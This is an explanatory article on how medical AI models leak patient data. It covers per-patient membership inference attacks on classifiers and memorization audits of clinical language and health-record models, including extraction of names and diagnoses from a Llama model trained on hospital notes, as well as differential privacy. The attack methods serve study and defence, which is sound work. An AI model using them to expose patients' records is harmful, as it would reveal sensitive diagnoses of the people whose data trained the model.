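Researchers used to judge membership risk by training one model and averaging an attack's success over every record. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June, measured it for each patient. They worked with seven datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
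| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Whether a skin problem was a growth, and if so whether it was malignant |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Three eye diseases and their severity |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
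| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | Whether the patient would go into hospital |

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records from their training data. An attacker can therefore submit Anna's X-ray, note the probability the model assigns to the correct diagnosis, and compare it with the probabilities from other models, some trained on her X-ray and some not. The attacker needs to query the target model only once and can pose as an ordinary user.

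For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They kept each patient's records together, because splitting them had made the risk look smaller. Every record was in the training data of 100 models and absent from the other 100. The team converted each probability *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which makes the two sets of results roughly bell-shaped, and calculated how easy they were to tell apart:

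AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation for models trained on the record, and μ_out and σ_out are those for the other models. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The result is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not.

Suppose the mean scores for Anna's X-ray are 2 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 88 and 73 percent. Both standard deviations are 0.5.

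1. The difference between the means is 2 − 1 = 1.
2. The combined spread is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71.
3. Dividing 1 by 0.71 gives about 1.41.
4. Φ(1.41) is about 0.92.

With 100 models on each side, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.02.

If a patient had several records, the team used the highest score, because finding one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data. This biases scores slightly upward. The women in EMBED had about 19 mammograms each, and even if none carried risk, chance alone would give a typical woman a top score of nearly 0.6. But chance could not plausibly produce scores near 1.

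### Near-perfect for a few, close to guessing on average

Every dataset had a small group of patients who were highly exposed to the attack, some with scores close to 1, even though the attack's average success was close to guessing. For example, if one patient in 1,000 has a score of 0.99 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is 0.5005. The models had not obviously overfitted. The team took steps to prevent it, and the models diagnosed new patients nearly as well as published models do.

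The emergency department records are the closest of the seven datasets to national health records. Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but 20 of the 64 fields in each record, leaving fields such as age, sex, main complaint, temperature and blood pressure. The attack generally weakened, but some patients still had high scores. Someone who had seen one hospital form might therefore tell whether certain patients were in the training data.

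Few real attackers could train 100 models on nearly the same data as their target, so these scores show how well the attack works under very good conditions. The team also tried a version that needs less computing, with one ready-made model for comparison and no specialised chips. It scored 0.61 and 0.65 on two public chest X-ray models. But the patients in the training data came from one hospital and those outside it from another, so the attack may partly have been telling the hospitals apart. An attacker with access to a model's parameters could do better than in any of these tests.

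China's trusted data spaces may allow several hospitals to train a model together without pooling their records. This doesn't protect patients from membership attacks, because the attacks work on the finished model.

### Larger models

Knolle and colleagues trained larger models on two of the datasets. They counted the skin images with a score of at least 0.95:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Share of images with near-perfect attack success |
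|---|---|
| Small network, about 1.5 million parameters | None |
| Larger network of the same type | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, small images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, larger images | 1 in 10 |

The last two rows also differ in image size, so the number of parameters does not explain the whole increase. Risk also rose with model size on the chest X-rays, though it was lower overall. The larger models were much better at diagnosing skin problems, but the transformers read chest X-rays worse than the smaller networks did, so the X-ray patients took on more risk for no medical gain.

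A trained model may reveal who is in its data because it has to learn from unusual cases to do well on similar ones later. If only one patient in the training data has a rare disease, it is hard for the model to learn about the disease without learning about that patient. If this explanation is right, some improvements in predicting rare diseases also reduce the privacy of people who have them.

These results do not directly establish a risk for national models. Foresight has about four parameters for each person in its data, whereas the small chest X-ray models had more than 40 for each patient. A model with fewer parameters per person should be less able to retain information about individuals, but Knolle and colleagues did not vary the number of patients to test this.

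### Who is most exposed

Knolle and colleagues also compared the 1 percent of records most exposed to the attack with the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, this group included 31 percent more records from Black patients than expected, 18 percent more from patients with cancer, and 126 percent more from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. A Medicaid patient's record therefore had about a 2.3 percent chance of being in the most exposed 1 percent.

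The mammograms showed larger differences. Images with findings that suggested cancer were nearly 13 times as common in the most exposed group as in the whole dataset, although the team had trained the models only to predict breast density, not to detect tumours. Images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common as expected.

Most of the large excesses were in groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset, but group size explains only part of the pattern because its link with risk was weak to moderate. Differences between races in the mammogram data may come from differences in breast density. The team could not test whether the differences between chest conditions were statistically significant, because one patient can have several conditions.

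This weakens the Foresight team's argument for including everyone's records. A model may need data on ethnic minorities and people with rare diseases to serve them well, but these patients may also face more of the privacy risk. Leaving out most of them would not solve this problem for those who remained, because they would be even rarer in the data.

### What the study leaves open

All the models in the study were classifiers, which estimate the probability of a diagnosis or outcome from a patient's data, whereas most national health-record models are generative. Knolle and colleagues say their attack would work on generative models with little or no change, but they did not test this, and training hundreds of large models would be expensive. They also do not know whether the same groups are more exposed to reconstruction or attribute attacks. Knolle told Physics World (*Privacy risks from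 medical AI are greater than previously thought*) that he plans to study generative health models next.

They recommend that developers report risk for each patient, restrict access to vulnerable models, or use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the model.

### Why membership matters less for a national model

*How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (2026) suggests asking whether people already know that someone is in a dataset, and whether being in it is sensitive. Almost everyone in England is in the NHS's records, so being in them reveals nothing about a person's health, but being in a cancer register reveals a diagnosis.

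What an outsider can conclude also depends on the odds, before any test, that Anna is in the training data. Suppose a test correctly flags half the people in a model's training data and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, which is roughly what a record-level AUC of 0.99 allows. A positive result then multiplies those odds by 500.

| Training data | Chance that Anna is in it before the test | Chance after a positive result |
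|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of people in England | 95% | 99.99% |
| 20,000 of England's 57 million people, all with one disease | 0.035% | 15% |
| The same register, when the outsider already suspects she has the disease | 10% | 98% |

The outsider learns almost nothing from the first result, while the third all but confirms Anna's illness. The second leaves her room to deny it, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) makes the same point about samples in general. But denial may not help her much against an insurer, which could charge her more based on a 15 percent chance. In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Knolle gives the example of a former cancer patient who pays more for insurance and never finds out why.

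*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that the usual tests do not measure a loss of privacy. If every candidate has lung cancer, learning which of them researchers picked at random for training reveals nothing new. This objection also applies to Knolle and colleagues' study, because each model learned from a random half of the patients. Their scores measure how much one person's record changes a model's answers, but whether that could hurt the person depends on who else might have been in the data.

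A national model can become sensitive if developers later adapt it using records from patients with one disease. An outsider who can show that a patient's record was in the second dataset learns that patient's diagnosis, even though the patient's presence in the original data was not secret.

For the national model itself, the greater worry is that an outsider could infer hidden attributes. Because the data cover everyone, the outsider can assume that Anna is included and use what they know about her to ask about the rest. Doubt about who was included protected Australian patients in a 10 percent sample, but a national dataset removes that doubt. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that an attacker can be certain of a hidden attribute only when the dataset is complete, and that the other conditions for certainty are strict and often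 unlikely to be met. For example, if several women share the facts the outsider knows about Anna, the model's answer may describe any of them.

A correct prediction about Anna does not show that the model memorized her record, because the prediction may come from general medical patterns. Developers can test for memorization by checking whether the model's predictions are more accurate for people in its training data than for similar people outside it. If a developer trains on the whole population, nobody is left for that comparison, so some people's records have to stay out of training.

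## How memorization audits work and what they can show

A memorization audit tests how much a model reveals about individuals in its training data. Auditors attack the model as an outsider would, then check its answers against the real records. It is hard to tell whether a correct answer comes from a memorized record or from general medical knowledge.

Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a 36-year-old who once had tuberculosis. If the auditor's prompt mentions weight loss and a cough, the model can predict tuberculosis from the symptoms, as a doctor would. If the prompt mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, the prediction probably comes from the patient's own record. Most prompts fall between these two cases.

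Auditors can compare training patients with people held out of training, compare the model with one that never saw the data, or plant random information that no medical knowledge could predict.

### Early tests on doctors' notes

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first audits of a medical model. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The team gave invented names to the patients in MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and trained BERT on their notes. They then gave the model sentences saying that a named patient had a condition, with the condition left blank, and scored every condition that could fill the blank.

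The model's AUC for linking patients to their conditions was 0.61, while ranking conditions by how common they were, without considering the patient, scored 0.93. Putting the patient's name in front of every sentence in the training notes barely helped, and the model's output did not reveal which names had appeared in training. A more advanced attack, which generated text and searched it for names, gave mixed results. Lehman and colleagues concluded that extracting health information was not trivial, but that better attacks might succeed. They still advised researchers to release only models trained on de-identified notes.

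Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu tested whether an outsider could tell which notes a model had trained on in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021). Their simplest attack guessed that a passage was in the training data if the model's error on it was below the training average. They measured leakage as the share of training passages the attack caught minus the share of other passages it wrongly flagged. The highest leakage was 7 percentage points, from an attack that used the model's internal workings. Leakage rose when they pooled all of a patient's notes, and patients with rarer diseases seemed more exposed.

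These results looked fairly reassuring, but the tests were weak. A model's error on a passage depends on how difficult the passage is as well as on whether the model has seen it, so a model can make larger errors on a dense, unusual note it was trained on than on a stock phrase it has never seen. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) attacked the models that Lehman's team had built. They corrected for difficulty with a reference model that had learned from published medical research and had never seen the patients' notes.

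| Result | Error alone | Error compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for one passage | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| AUC for all of a patient's notes | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Training passages found, with 10% false alarms | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| AUC for one passage, with the patient's name added to every sentence | 0.56 | 0.96 |

The last row is the most worrying for auditors because adding names made the training passages easier to detect, yet the model looked safer on the weak test.

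The 2022 attack detects only membership in the training data, so it does not show that an outsider could learn a patient's diagnosis from these models. But the models retained much more about their training notes than the simple tests suggested.

### Six tests for a model of coded records

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their audit for models that learn from codes. They tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital. They assumed an outsider could only send the model prompts. The shortest prompts contained only the patient's age, and longer ones added the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record.

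| Test | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Had the model continue 3,000 training patients' records and measured how close it came to the real ones | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the closest were mostly routine laboratory results |
| Sensitive diagnosis | Removed a stigmatised condition from the prompt and counted how often the model predicted it | Age alone flagged nobody; 50 codes flagged up to 202 patients in a category |
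| Probing | Trained a second model to find sensitive diagnoses in the first model's internal summary of a record | Close to guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Membership | Compared the model's scores for records inside and outside the training data | No statistically significant difference |
| Changed details | Altered the age in prompts that had produced a sensitive diagnosis | Similar predictions at similar ages in the two main examples |
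| Subgroups | Repeated the tests for patients with very rare codes and for people over 85 | Two worrying rare codes; nobody flagged among the over-85s |

The sensitive-diagnosis test covered substance abuse, mental illness and infections such as HIV. The auditors used the model to generate many possible futures for each patient, and flagged the patient if more than 30 percent of them contained the condition. Given 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental illness, and 72 percent of those patients had it, compared with about 6 percent of all patients. The test found only 11 percent of the patients with mental illness.

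Some of these predictions were medically reasonable. One flagged patient's prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. Low counts are common in people with HIV, so a doctor might also have suspected it.

Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had come to the emergency department and gone home soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of the futures it generated. The auditors counted this as a failure because they saw nothing in the prompt to justify the diagnosis. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, and an emergency doctor might well ask this patient about alcohol. The result also barely exceeded the 30 percent limit. Without a comparison to similar patients outside the training data, nobody can tell whether the prediction came from this patient's memorized record or from patterns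 in other patients' records.

The age-change test is meant to settle such cases. Suppose a model predicts alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old. If it has learned a general pattern, it should predict much the same for a 47-year-old with an identical history. If it has memorized one person, the prediction should fall sharply when that person's details change. Tonekaboni and colleagues report results for a patient with hepatitis C and one with alcohol abuse, though they do not say whether the second is the 48-year-old. Both predictions held at nearby ages. The alcohol prediction fell at much older ages, which suggests that the model had learned how drinking problems vary with age.

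This test can be wrong in both directions. Some diagnoses become much more common at a particular age, for example when a screening programme begins, so a sudden change in the model's prediction need not mean memorization. A model could also recognise a patient from an unusual run of illnesses and ignore the age, in which case the test would miss the memorization. The auditors suggest changing rare diagnoses too, but these often matter medically, so changing one may also change the correct prediction.

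In the subgroup test, the prompt was the patient's age and a code that appeared only once in the training data. The two worrying codes were for dependence on sedatives and for a mild manic episode. Each code almost gives away the sensitive condition by itself, since the auditors were looking for substance abuse and mental illness. The result for people over 85 is reassuring but rests on few cases, because few people that old had any of the sensitive conditions.

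Nobody knows what a real model has memorized, so it is hard to check whether these tests would detect it. An auditor can instead try the tests on a positive control, a model known to have memorized something. Tonekaboni and colleagues built a toy one using strings of digits. Whenever a string began with 0 and 1, the model produced a rare 9 later. Changing the first digit cut the share of outputs containing a 9 from 100 percent to about 2.4 percent, so the changed-details test detected the memorization. The probing test detected it too. These results show that the tests can detect a complete and simple memory, but a real model's memory of a patient is likely to be partial.

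### An audit with planted labels

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, compared training patients with held-out patients throughout. The team, mostly at Imperial College London, trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, or about 217 parameters per patient, compared with about four for Foresight. They ran each test on a version of the model from early in training, the version with the lowest error on held-out patients, and the final version.

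The reconstruction test used records from 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients. The model received up to 400 tokens of each record and predicted the next 100. Its accuracy improved with longer prompts for both groups. With the longest prompts, the two later versions of the model were only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for training patients than for held-out patients. An auditor who tested only training patients could have mistaken accuracy that the model also achieved on held-out patients for memorization.

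The depression test used 300 patients from each group who had the diagnosis. The prompt was the shortest opening of the record that matched no other patient in the training data, and it never mentioned depression. The model then continued each record 20 times. These are the results for the version with the lowest error:

| Patients | Continuations that included depression |
|---|---|
| Training patients with depression | 16.4% |
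| Held-out patients with depression | 16.8% |
| Training patients without depression | 11.0% |
| Held-out patients without depression | 12.0% |

The model showed no sign of having memorized who had depression, and it often predicted depression for people without the diagnosis. But the result cannot rule out a few serious leaks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups ran from −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points. If the model had revealed the diagnosis of five of the 300 training patients every time, the average for those 300 would have risen by only about 1.4 points. Stibbe and colleagues also note that the diagnosis may have come too late in some records for the test to reach it.

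The third test used canaries, random information planted in training data that a model can recover only by memorizing it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2019. Stibbe and colleagues trained a second copy of their model after adding a random letter, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Nothing in a medical history can predict that letter, so a model that favours the right one more often than chance must have retained something about the patient.

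They measured this in three steps:

1. The model reads the whole record and gives each letter a score. The difference *d* is the right letter's score minus the wrong one's.
2. A formula turns this into the probability of the right letter: π = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).
3. The memorization score is μ = 2π − 1. It is 0 if the model has no preference, 1 if it is certain and right, and −1 if it is certain and wrong.

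Suppose Anna's letter is A, and the model scores A 0.4 higher than B. Then π is about 0.60 and μ is about 0.20. One such score doesn't show memorization, because the model will lean towards the right letter for half the patients by chance. The auditors therefore compared how many patients had scores above 0.1 with how many had scores below −0.1. In the version with the lowest error, 30,529 training patients were above and 22,311 below, a difference equal to 3.6 percent of all training patients. Among held-out patients, the two numbers were almost equal.

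The AUCs show how well each version told patients with an A from patients with a B:

| Version of the model | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Lowest error | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Final | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Control, overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The rise from 0.512 to 0.549 is small but far larger than chance would produce. The model had retained a little information about many patients but had strongly memorized almost none. The version with the lowest error assigned a probability above 75 percent to a letter for only two of the 228,508 training patients, and it was wrong about one of them. The team deliberately trained the overfitted control model too long on very few people. Its perfect score shows that the test detects strong memorization, but not that it would detect a handful of memorized patients in a model that had mostly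 learned general patterns.

The test differs from a real leak because it used a planted letter rather than a diagnosis, and because the model was given the patient's entire record before choosing, which few outsiders could supply. The letters were also planted in a separate model, so the results are only indirect evidence about the original. The comparison is reasonable because the two models performed almost identically on five hospital prediction tasks, with average AUCs of 0.817 and 0.815.

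Canaries would suit a model trained on a whole population, because the random letter provides the comparison without keeping anyone's record out of training. The main drawback is the need for a second training run, but this may be practical, since Foresight's training took four days.

### Models trained on hospital notes

Language models trained on doctors' notes can leak much more, as Li, Qian and colleagues found in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026). They adapted existing language models to diagnosis using notes from 10,000 patients at Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut. They left names and dates in the notes so that they could count how many the models reproduced.

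After training, one of the models, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, put the right diagnosis first for 54.8 percent of new patients, up from 48.6 percent. The auditors then gave this model the opening of each training note, let it write the rest, and counted how often it reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row exactly.

| Length of the opening | Before training on the notes | After |
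|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The middle column gives the baseline this audit needs. The original model had never seen the notes, so its 7.2 percent presumably comes from standard phrases and text it could copy from the opening. Most of the rise after training comes from the model memorizing the notes.

Across 10,000 outputs, the trained model reproduced 3,192 identifying details that matched the patients' notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places. Software found these, and people checked them. Li and colleagues then read 200 outputs that overlapped strongly with the notes and found 30 identifying details that the software had missed. Most of these gave the patient's sex, which a model can guess correctly half the time. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use, family relationships and unusual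 treatments. Removing names before training would have prevented many of the leaks but left much of these other sensitive details.

Memorization also began before overfitting. Developers normally stop training when the model's error on new patients stops falling, because the model overfits after that point. In a second model, the share of copied passages had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but the error kept falling until the seventh. Stopping when the error is lowest therefore limits memorization but does not prevent it. Stibbe and colleagues found the same pattern in codes, where the version with the lowest error had the strongest trace of the random letters.

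These results do not carry over directly to national models of coded records. Notes contain names and distinctive sentences that coded records lack, and the Yale model had 800,000 parameters for each patient whose notes it learned from. Li and colleagues did not try deliberate attacks, though, so 3,192 is a minimum for that model.

### What a clean result proves

Memorization audits can establish only a minimum for how much a model leaks. If an audit extracts 50 patients' diagnoses, the model leaks at least that many. An audit that extracts nothing shows only that the attacks the auditors tried failed on the version of the model they tested.

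A large enough sample can put an upper limit on how many people those particular attacks would expose. Suppose an auditor tests 300 patients, chosen at random from the 57 million in a national model's training data, and finds no leaks. If a share *p* of all patients is exposed, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. The auditor can therefore rule out rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but as many as 570,000 people could still be exposed.

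| Patients tested, with no leaks found | Highest share that could still be exposed | People out of 57 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 570,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 57,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,700 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 57 |

These limits assume that the test detects every exposed patient. If it detects only one in five, each figure in the last two columns is five times as high, and nearly three million people could be exposed even if a test of 300 patients finds none. A factor of five is realistic, because the 2022 attack on clinical notes found five times as many training passages as the older method at the same rate of false alarms.

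The sample must also include the people most at risk. If all the leaks are in a group that makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing nobody from that group.

A clean result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. An auditor who tested only the early version of Stibbe and colleagues' model would have found almost no trace of the random letters. Further training does not reliably erase what a model has learned, either. Li and colleagues adapted Meditron, a medical language model, to answer exam questions and found that it retained up to 87 percent of the guideline text it had memorized. A hospital that adapts a national model for its own use therefore needs a new audit that covers the original patients as well as its own.

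No finite test can prove safety, and regulators approve drugs after trials on a few thousand people, so memorization audits should not have to provide certainty either. But regulators can withdraw a drug if doctors report side effects after approval, whereas nobody can recall copies of a released model. Attackers would also look for whatever the audit missed, while people do not search for a drug's side effects in order to exploit them.

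### What would make an audit informative

An informative audit would report how exposed the worst-affected patients are, as well as the average. Knolle and colleagues found that medical classifiers could look safe on average and still expose a few patients almost completely. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports a similar gap for methods meant to protect models trained on photographs. When false alarms were held to one in 1,000, attacks detected the most vulnerable images between two and more than 50 times as often as typical ones. One method looked among the most private on average but was second worst for the most vulnerable images. That study's canaries imitated vulnerable images, for example by carrying a wrong label. A national audit could plant invented patients with very unusual histories, which would be a harder test than adding a letter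 to everyone's record.

The positive control should resemble the leak the auditor is worried about. A model overfitted to 1,000 people shows only whether a test works at all. A better control would be a copy of the real model trained with the records of a few hundred patients repeated many times, so that it memorizes those patients but not the rest. The share of them that the audit fails to find would show how often it misses someone, a figure needed for the calculation for 300 patients. Stibbe and colleagues report controls for reconstruction and for the random letters but not for the depression test, so nobody knows how strongly a model must memorize a depression diagnosis before that test detects it.

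Auditors should also specify what kind of attacker they are testing against. Anna's cousin knows a few illnesses from different decades, but not the first 50 codes of her record in order. A hospital employee might know those codes, and someone who has downloaded the model can inspect its parameters. Published audits mostly imitate the employee. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic attacker, who knew the content of the training text but not its exact wording. Their attack on a model that answers questions about patients' records had an AUC of 0.54, the same as when the attacker knew the exact wording. Neither version used a reference model like the one that made the 2022 attack much stronger, so the score may be low because the attack was weak or because the model is safe.

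The audit should test every patient in rare groups, such as people with a particular rare disease, ethnic minorities in small areas, and people with unusual combinations of illnesses. This only requires sending the model more prompts, and it removes sampling uncertainty.

Independent auditors would have less reason to choose tests that the model passes. Tonekaboni, Stibbe, Li and their colleagues all tested models that their own teams had trained or helped to develop. Adibvafa Fallahpour, a joint first author of the six-test audit, had also led the paper that introduced EHRMamba. All three teams published results that count against their models, and their ties to the models don't mean that their tests were lenient. But a health service that wants to release a model it has paid for has more at stake than a university team. An outside auditor would need access to the training data as well as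 the model, which means working inside the secure environment. The auditor would also need the right skills, though AI agents may help. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), agents carried out a written security audit that included a membership test, and two of the three models completed every run.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as passing before seeing the results. Stibbe and colleagues call an AUC of 0.549 weak memorization, while Nemecek and colleagues call 0.54 limited but measurable leakage. Both descriptions are fair, but a data holder can't use either to decide whether to release the model. A usable standard would specify the attacker, the type of leak and the largest acceptable share of exposed patients, both overall and in each rare group. For example, it might require that an attacker who knows five of a patient's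 diagnoses can use the model's memory to confirm a sixth for fewer than one patient in 10,000. An auditor would then know that finding no leaks among 300 patients is far from enough, and that the test would need about 30,000.

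## Differential privacy and other protections during training

Developers can limit what a model learns about each person during training, instead of only testing afterwards what it has retained. The main method is differential privacy, which limits each person's influence on the model. This limit also holds against attacks that nobody has tried.

### What the guarantee says

Imagine training a model twice, once with Anna's record and once without it. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires every possible result to be almost as likely in one run as in the other. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, give the standard formula:

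Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one entry, and O is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, usually no more than one divided by the size of the dataset.

The formula also limits membership attacks. Let O be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that Anna's record was in the training data. The attacker's success rate then has a ceiling:

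share of members caught ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

Suppose the attacker wrongly flags 1 percent of people outside the training data, and δ is small enough to ignore.

- **With ε = 1**, e^ε is about 2.72, so the attacker catches at most 2.7 percent of members. Flagging people at random would catch 1 percent.
- **With ε = 8**, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a ceiling of 2,981 percent, which is no limit at all. Applying the guarantee in reverse, to the people the attacker clears, gives a ceiling of 99.97 percent.

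An ε of 8 still restricts an attacker who can tolerate very few false alarms when guessing whose records were used in training. If the attacker wrongly flags only one in 100,000 people whose records were not used, they can correctly identify at most about 3 percent of those whose records were.

The same numbers limit how much an outsider can learn about Anna. If someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she is in a disease register, a model trained on that register with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to 23 percent at most. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.7 percent.

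These limits hold even if the attacker has every other record and can inspect the model's parameters. But they cover only what the model learned from Anna's own record, so they don't stop an outsider from using general medical patterns to guess her hidden attributes.

### Clipping and noise

The usual method changes each small step of training:

1. The software takes a batch of examples and works out how each one would change the model's parameters.
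2. It shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and Anna's unusual history would cause a change of 5, the software cuts it to a fifth.
3. It averages the changes across the batch.
4. It adds random noise, in proportion to the limit, and updates the model.

Each training step uses up some privacy, and accounting software tracks the total. Adding up the losses from each step overestimates the total loss. With tighter accounting, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each give a total ε of about 1 instead of 100.

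Querying or copying a model after training does not weaken its differential privacy guarantee, because neither uses the records again. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this in their account of the theory, but their recommendations treat each query as weakening the guarantee. That is true only of systems that go back to the records for each answer, or of models that continue to learn from them.

### Protecting a record or protecting a patient

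Developers usually apply differential privacy to one record at a time, but a patient may have many. Knolle and colleagues tested the effect on patients by training 200 medical classifiers at each of several levels of record-level protection, on electrocardiograms (heart traces) and on mammograms. Stronger protection reduced the risk to patients, and in most settings no patient's attack score exceeded the ceiling implied by the guarantee. At ε = 1, some patients' scores exceeded it. This did not violate the guarantee, which covered single records, because these patients had several.

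For a person with several records, the general rule multiplies ε by the number of records. A woman with 19 mammograms, about the average in that dataset, would have an ε of 19 instead of 1. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Its chest X-ray model had an ε of 1.99 for each image, but about 247 for a patient with 124 images, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. These are worst-case calculations, and the real leak may be much smaller.

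Developers can avoid this by treating all of a patient's records as a single example. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, compared record-level and patient-level protection on two sets of electrocardiograms, one from 1.8 million patients. They tested whether training on a patient's earlier traces changed the model's predictions for later ones. With record-level protection, predictions still changed for a substantial share of traces, even at ε = 1. With patient-level protection, they found no effect on any trace in the larger dataset and an effect on at most two later traces in the smaller one.

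The study also shows that memorization can harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. When patients returned with a condition that was absent from their earlier records, unprotected models trained on those records missed it more often than models trained without them. Some predictions still showed an effect more than 25 years later. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and the deployment was simulated. But a national model would mostly serve the people whose records trained it, so patient-level protection could improve their care as well as their privacy.

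Patient-level protection should suit health-record models, because their natural training example is one person's whole history. Developers who cut long histories into pieces would have to group the pieces by patient before clipping. Duplicate entries and similarities between relatives' records can weaken the guarantee, since it assumes each person's data are separate.

### The cost in accuracy

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy in medical AI published up to March 2025. Models usually stayed close to their unprotected accuracy at an ε of about 10 but often fell well below it at about 1. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, found larger losses when they trained models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes. The last row of the table gives their best results with differential privacy, and the other rows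 come from the review. F1 combines missed and false codes into one score, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Measure | No protection | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.92 (ε = 0.5) |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 0.90 | 0.87 (ε = 7.9) | 0.84 (ε = 0.5) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |
| Health records, for a model that generates synthetic ones | AUC | 0.80 | 0.68 (ε = 10) | 0.66 (ε = 1) |
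| Discharge notes | F1 | 0.52 | 0.33 (ε = 6) | 0.26 (ε = 2) |

Performance fell least on images, which make up most of the evidence. The review found few studies of records that follow patients over time, the kind of data that national models use.

Differential privacy can make a model worse without much changing its score on some measures. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) reports that it barely changed the AUC of a model predicting deaths, but noticeably lowered the model's scores on F1 and another measure that depends on how many of its warnings are correct. Training also took 4.1 times as long. At that ratio, Foresight's four days of training would become about 16, which would be manageable for a health service.

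Protecting privacy without losing much accuracy is harder for rare conditions. Suppose the noise added in one training step is as strong as the combined influence of 50 patients. A pattern shared by 1,000 patients in the batch would still be clear, but a pattern shared by five would be lost. Repeated steps average out some of the noise, but the model still learns less about rare diseases than about common ones.

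Dufour and Duncan's results fit this explanation. They tested only the 50 most common codes, but even among these, the model trained on private synthetic notes did worse on the less common ones. At ε = 6, its F1 for high blood pressure, the most common code, was 0.59, compared with 0.73 without protection. For acid reflux, the tenth most common, it was 0.23, compared with 0.53.

Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study across several hospitals in which the performance lost to differential privacy depended on how difficult a condition was to diagnose, not on the size of the patient's demographic group. Performance fell most for complex and rare conditions. At ε between 5 and 10, differences between groups stayed stable. However, few studies check for such differences, and one on speech disorders found that performance fell more for some age groups than for others.

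*INO-SGD* (2026) describes the resulting conflict. People with rare diseases are likely to want the strongest privacy, but predicting those diseases may be the model's main purpose. These patients can also be among the most exposed without protection, so developers cannot solve the problem by exempting them from it.

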